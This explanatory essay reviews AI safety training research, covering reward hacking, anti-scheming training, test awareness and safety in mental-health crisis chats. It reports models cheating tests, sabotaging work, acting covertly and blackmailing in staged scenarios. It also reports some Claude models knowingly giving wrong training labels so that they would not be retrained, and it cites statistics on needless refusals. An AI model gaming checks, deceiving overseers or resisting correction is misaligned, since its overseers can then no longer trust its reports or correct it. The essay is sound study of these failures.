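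OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result for a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. After further training in mathematics and coding, these two copies and a third trained on neither set did about equally well on agent tests. The documents were scenarios in which an AI picks a good or bad action, rather than discussions of a constitution, and the model had no other safety training, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it shows that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs is not enough.

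### What feedback on chats leaves out

Claude 4's history suggests that rewards for good behavior in chats may not affect an agent that uses tools. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, another Anthropic study. They trained a model by RL on programming tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating (called reward hacking), for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either.

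The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations could miss this misbehavior. Using more varied safety prompts was an effective remedy, as was preventing the cheating in the first place. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, so that it did not learn to see itself as breaking rules.

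Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly, starting from Claude Sonnet 4's base model. Their original RL prompts contained harmful requests with little or no background. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions, but left the user's request the same. The tools were never useful, and a person was always present in the conversation. Even so, misbehavior on the honeypots fell faster during training, by a small but statistically significant amount.

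OpenAI found that the effects of rewarding a model in conversations can carry over further when the conversations are difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a model with a reward for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. Each conversation tested one of these traits under pressure and had its own scoring criteria. In one, a director wants to update the software of hundreds of working warehouse robots just to make their lights look brighter for a visitor.

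These conversations made up only 5 percent of the RL data. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on standard data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on 3. It was less deceptive when using tools, although none of the added training targeted tool use. When the researchers limited the added conversations to health, the model still improved on tests of cheating and deception in other fields.

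As with Anthropic's advice data, conversations about hard choices improved the behavior of agents. Kutasov and colleagues also report that using their prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to SFT, though they give no figures. The content of the training seems to matter more here than whether it uses demonstrations or rewards, which fits the newer findings in the wider dispute over SFT and RL.

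Behavior learned from bad rewards can carry over just as well. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes RL tasks in which a model could get more reward by ignoring limits on how it was supposed to work. The model came to violate limits often, even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and it did so in new tasks too. When the model had learned to respect limits, it also respected them in new tasks.

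Documents don't seem to protect a model against this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping for the same protection that inoculation prompting gives. The models described reward hacking favorably, but still became broadly misaligned after RL taught them to do it. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in the same setting. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would protect a model whose other training rewards cheating.

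### Reasoning from written safety rules

Anthropic used its constitution mainly to write better training data. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall the company's safety rules and apply them before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Put the relevant safety rules into the prompt and have a model reason about a request before responding.
2. Keep the good responses, judged by a second model that can read the rules.
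3. Remove the rules from the prompts and use the results for SFT, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Continue with RL, using the second model's judgment as part of the reward.

The method combines a hand-written standard, demonstrations and rewards. In an example from OpenAI's o1 model, a user uses a simple code to hide a request for help evading the police. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping with crimes, and refuses. A model trained only to refuse certain phrases might have missed the encoded request.

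OpenAI reported in 2024 that this training worked well in unfamiliar situations. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research. They taught models rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing poor work. Across 26 tests that differed from the training data, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. At that rate, an agent performing a million tasks under similar conditions would still act covertly in about 4,000.

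### Does the model know that it is a test?

All of these results come from staged situations. If a model recognizes them as tests, it may behave well only because it expects to be watched. In the original blackmail study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested.

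A calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose that a model has those two rates and recognizes the test in 20 percent of runs. Its measured blackmail rate is

0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 55.1 ≈ 45 percent.

If further training makes the model recognize the test in 95 percent of runs but changes nothing else, the measured blackmail rate drops to about 9 percent. Recognition alone could not bring it below 6.5 percent. To reach zero, the model would also have to behave better in the runs it recognizes as tests, in the runs it doesn't, or in both.

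Kutasov and colleagues reduced one version of this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail test became public. Those models could not have read about the test, but they could still have noticed that the situation looked contrived. Later models may well have read about the test.

Training on documents could make a model more likely to recognize a blackmail scenario. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about good AIs and documents about bad ones both led to less blackmail than no documents. Stories about misbehaving AIs seem unlikely to improve a model's values, but they might help it recognize the scenario. The researchers say future work should check this possibility. In separate work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or supervised as RL on their general abilities continued.

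Schoen and colleagues found that models were less likely to act covertly when they were aware of being tested. Some of the fall from 13 to 0.4 percent may therefore come from models recognizing the tests.

The problem has become harder to avoid. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic found that its new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. The model may consider that possibility without believing it, and neither finding shows that it would behave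 worse in real use. But when a model almost always suspects a test, researchers have few runs without that suspicion to compare with the rest.

New scenarios offer a partial check. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues acknowledge Anthropic's progress on the blackmail test, but they looked for other failures and found them in models from several companies. Some models helped a user hide fraud. When asked to label conversations for training, several Claude models knowingly gave wrong labels if the correct ones would have trained a future model out of behavior they considered ethical. The researchers chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

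The false labels also suggest a risk of teaching values instead of narrow rules. A model that reasons about right and wrong may decide that its judgment justifies deceiving the people it works for. The study doesn't link the labels to any particular training, and Claude's constitution forbids such deception.

Most of the favorable evidence comes from developers who studied their own models, often with tests they designed. Anthropic also used Claude to write and filter the training data. Outside groups can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its training. The independent work by Baines and colleagues used open models and much simpler training, so it can't establish how well Anthropic's methods work on Claude.

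Training on near-copies of the blackmail test put the rare case in the training data. Models trained with the advice, the documents or the chat-based rewards were tested on new combinations of familiar elements, because pretraining had already covered office email, tools, affairs and blackmail. None of the tests isolated a new kind of event.

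## Conversations with people in danger: expert examples and rules used as rewards

OpenAI has estimated how often ChatGPT talks to people who may be in danger, though nobody knows how often an office agent will come across material for blackmail. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and impaired judgment). About one message in 2,000 contains an explicit or implicit sign of suicidal thoughts or intent.

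These conversations are a small share of the total, but there are many of them. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of over 900 million ChatGPT users. If that many people use it each week, 0.15 percent is about 1.35 million people. OpenAI therefore has far more examples to learn from than a carmaker has of children running out from behind parked vehicles.

Finding the examples is harder. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the messages that show suicide risk and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 of the 500 that show risk and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so more than two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. Developers also rarely learn what happened to the person afterward, so in training they have to score the reply instead of the outcome.

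### What the clinicians contributed

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with an October 2025 update to its GPT-5 model. Some wrote ideal replies and others rated replies from different models. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65 percent less common in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimated drop was also 65 percent for conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and 80 percent for those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot.

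Clinicians reviewed over 1,800 replies and found a smaller improvement, though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They judged that the new model gave 52 percent fewer poor replies about suicide and self-harm and 39 percent fewer in other difficult mental health conversations. In automated tests of those other conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 92 percent for the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built this test around cases its existing models handled badly, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on typical conversations.

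The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies. If every reply had one correct rating and clinicians made independent mistakes, 74 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 85 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 94 percent of the time. But voting can't settle disagreements about what good care is, and some of these disagreements probably are. Expert judgment is therefore a much less certain standard than a program that checks whether an arithmetic expression equals 24.

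In its report, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the clinicians' work became demonstrations and how much became rewards. Anthropic says it uses RL for these conversations, with advice from in-house experts, and bases the rewards on people's preferences and its own ideas about Claude's character. Neither company reports what each component contributed.

### Turning written rules into a reward

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier OpenAI method that combines hand-written rules with RL. Human ratings had caused problems. For example, some raters ranked replies about self-harm higher if they included a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

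The researchers instead wrote propositions, short statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "the reply contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. Each probability is multiplied by a weight *w*, and the sum is added to the usual reward for helpfulness:

*R*(total) = *R*(helpful) + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*.

Suppose a user writes that they have been very sad and want to end it all. Reply A expresses sympathy and gently suggests talking to a mental health professional. Reply B expresses sympathy but calls the thought selfish and doesn't mention help. The weights and probabilities below are invented for illustration.

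| Proposition | Weight | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the person's feelings | +2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gently encourages seeking help | +2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Recommends professional help | +1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Judges the person | −3 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Contains unsafe content | −6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weighted sum is 4.53 for A and 0.79 for B. If the helpfulness reward is 1 for A and 3 for B, the totals are 5.53 and 3.79, so A still scores higher. The software chooses the weights using examples that the rules have already ranked, with a target gap of at least 1 point between each better reply and each worse one. Here the gap is 1.74, so this pair would not change the weights.

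The real reward for self-harm messages used 18 propositions and five summary categories, such as "ideal". The researchers labeled only 518 replies by hand, to improve the instructions for the model that scores the propositions. They can change a rule and refit the weights in minutes, while changing the standard for human ratings may require collecting new ones.

However, the quality of the reward depends on the quality of its rules. Under this example policy, an ideal reply about self-harm contained no links or other specific resources. A 2026 benchmark written by clinicians often required the reply to name a suitable crisis service. A model trained with the 2024 rules could therefore learn to leave out information that these clinicians consider important.

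### Comparison with human-labeled data

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained only to be helpful with two others, one also trained on human-labeled safety data and one also trained with rule-based rewards. The table gives their failure rates in percent.

| Training | Unsafe replies, human evaluation | Needless refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe replies, automated evaluation | Needless refusals, automated evaluation |
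|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Human-labeled safety data | 0.0 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance if unsafe replies and needless refusals count equally, but human-labeled data led to the fewest unsafe replies. One unsafe reply to a person in crisis could do more harm than many needless refusals, although refusing to talk to them can also be harmful.

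The researchers also had to fix the human-labeled data before this comparison. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test, because too few examples showed that refusing a safe request was wrong, so they added examples of bad refusals.

We can learn little from these results about the quality of replies to people in distress, because the requests in the human evaluation called for either a normal answer or a flat refusal. None called for a sympathetic reply like the one in the example above. The researchers found that their model was initially poor at sympathetic replies. It improved when they oversampled prompts that called for them, raising their number in training from about a quarter of the number of safe requests to about the same number.

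### Separating demonstrations from rewards

Another experiment with a smaller model tested demonstrations and rule-based rewards separately. All four versions finished training with RL that rewarded helpfulness. The figures are percentages, and the last column covers requests the model should flatly refuse.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
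|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Demonstrations only | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Rule-based reward only | 95.8 | 88.8 | 62 |
| Both | 94.5 | 93.7 | 77 |

The reward improved safety more than the demonstrations did, but it also caused more needless refusals. Using both recovered most of the lost usefulness. Before RL, 56 percent of the refusals from the model trained on demonstrations were in the ideal style. After RL with a reward for helpfulness alone, that share fell to zero. Good demonstrations can therefore lose their effect if later training rewards something else.

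A language model wrote these demonstrations, and they covered hate speech, crime and erotic content as well as self-harm. None of the studies discussed here separates the effect of clinicians' demonstrations from the effect of rewards in crisis conversations. We can infer at most that expert examples probably help a model start with suitable replies, and that later rewards need to support the same behavior. The examples may work better if they include reasons, as Anthropic's did in the blackmail tests.

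### From general rules to criteria for each conversation

Later methods use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubrics made with expert guidance trained models better on medical questions than rubrics that a model wrote alone. A model trained with full rubrics also scored higher on a medical benchmark than one trained with only the essential criteria (37.2 percent versus 34.9 percent).

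*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives an example close to a crisis. A user who gave birth a month earlier describes severe daily mood swings. The original model offered sympathy and reassurance, while the model trained with rubrics also checked for risk of self-harm and referred her to a clinician. This single selected example doesn't show how often the training helps.

OpenAI now calls its approach "safe completion", in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds carefully to the rest. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) applies this approach to conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually.

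### Does good behavior last?

A chatbot rereads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so its mistakes can compound, as they do in imitation learning. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that it is difficult to keep models safe throughout a conversation.

Anthropic tested this in three ways. The table shows the percentage of appropriate responses. In the test in the last column, a model had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly.

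| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The models score almost the same on the single-message test but differ greatly in longer conversations. The tests use different scenarios and standards, so the gap between columns does not directly measure how much a model worsens as conversations get longer.

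In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each recommendation to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. The chatbot recommended help in its first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations. After that, the average number of refusals before it stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

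A model can keep recommending help without giving good care. The Claude models rarely repeated their recommendation to seek help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing it. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. Among all replies that urged outside help, only 2 percent asked what was keeping the person from seeking it. A rule that only checks whether a reply mentions a crisis line would miss these differences.

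Pushback also caused problems in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots. In conversations without a special prompt about teenage users, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager objected to an answer.

Finished products may do better than the models inside them. Common Sense Media (2026) tested the Claude app and website with teenage accounts and found that Claude held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues tested later versions of the models, without the instructions and crisis banners that an app can add.

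Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested how five models responded to a simulated user with growing delusions. According to 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on, which suggests that safety does not always decline in long conversations.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it announced a further 50 percent improvement in safe responses to long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after, so this could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. It also began giving ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations, which improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm tests. The notes help ChatGPT respond to danger that isn't apparent from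 any single conversation, but OpenAI must keep sensitive information for a time to provide them.

### Indirect signs and other languages

People in danger don't always say so. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies recommended support but also supplied the harmful material.

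As in the school bus example, a weighted sum can allow this if the points for sympathy and referral outweigh the penalty for harmful content. It can also happen if the scoring model doesn't classify the content as harmful. Transluce's results don't show whether either problem caused the replies it found.

Models can also recognize danger without responding well to it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations, using weighted criteria that clinicians had revised or written. The median model met 94.5 percent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 46.0 percent of those for calming the situation. When models met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, they still missed at least one recommended step toward help 35.3 percent of the time, although in most of those cases they offered some route to human help.

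The average score was 74.2 percent for single messages and 68.5 percent for conversations, most of which had only three user messages. Rein and colleagues could not establish why conversations scored lower, because clinicians did not agree well enough when rating individual turns. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers tried to provoke failures from one Gemini model and succeeded in 18. Without a matching set of short conversations, this result doesn't show how much length mattered.

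There is much less evidence about languages other than English. DistressBench and the study of refused help used only English. OpenAI's wider network of clinicians has worked in 60 countries, but its 2025 report doesn't break the results down by language. Good behavior in English may carry over, but a model also needs to recognize local ways of expressing distress and recommend help available where the person lives.

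The single-message tests covered a rare case that appeared in training. Refused help, gradual warning signs and requests for farewell notes mostly combined familiar elements in new ways, although the companies may have trained on similar conversations. None of the tests isolated a new kind of event.
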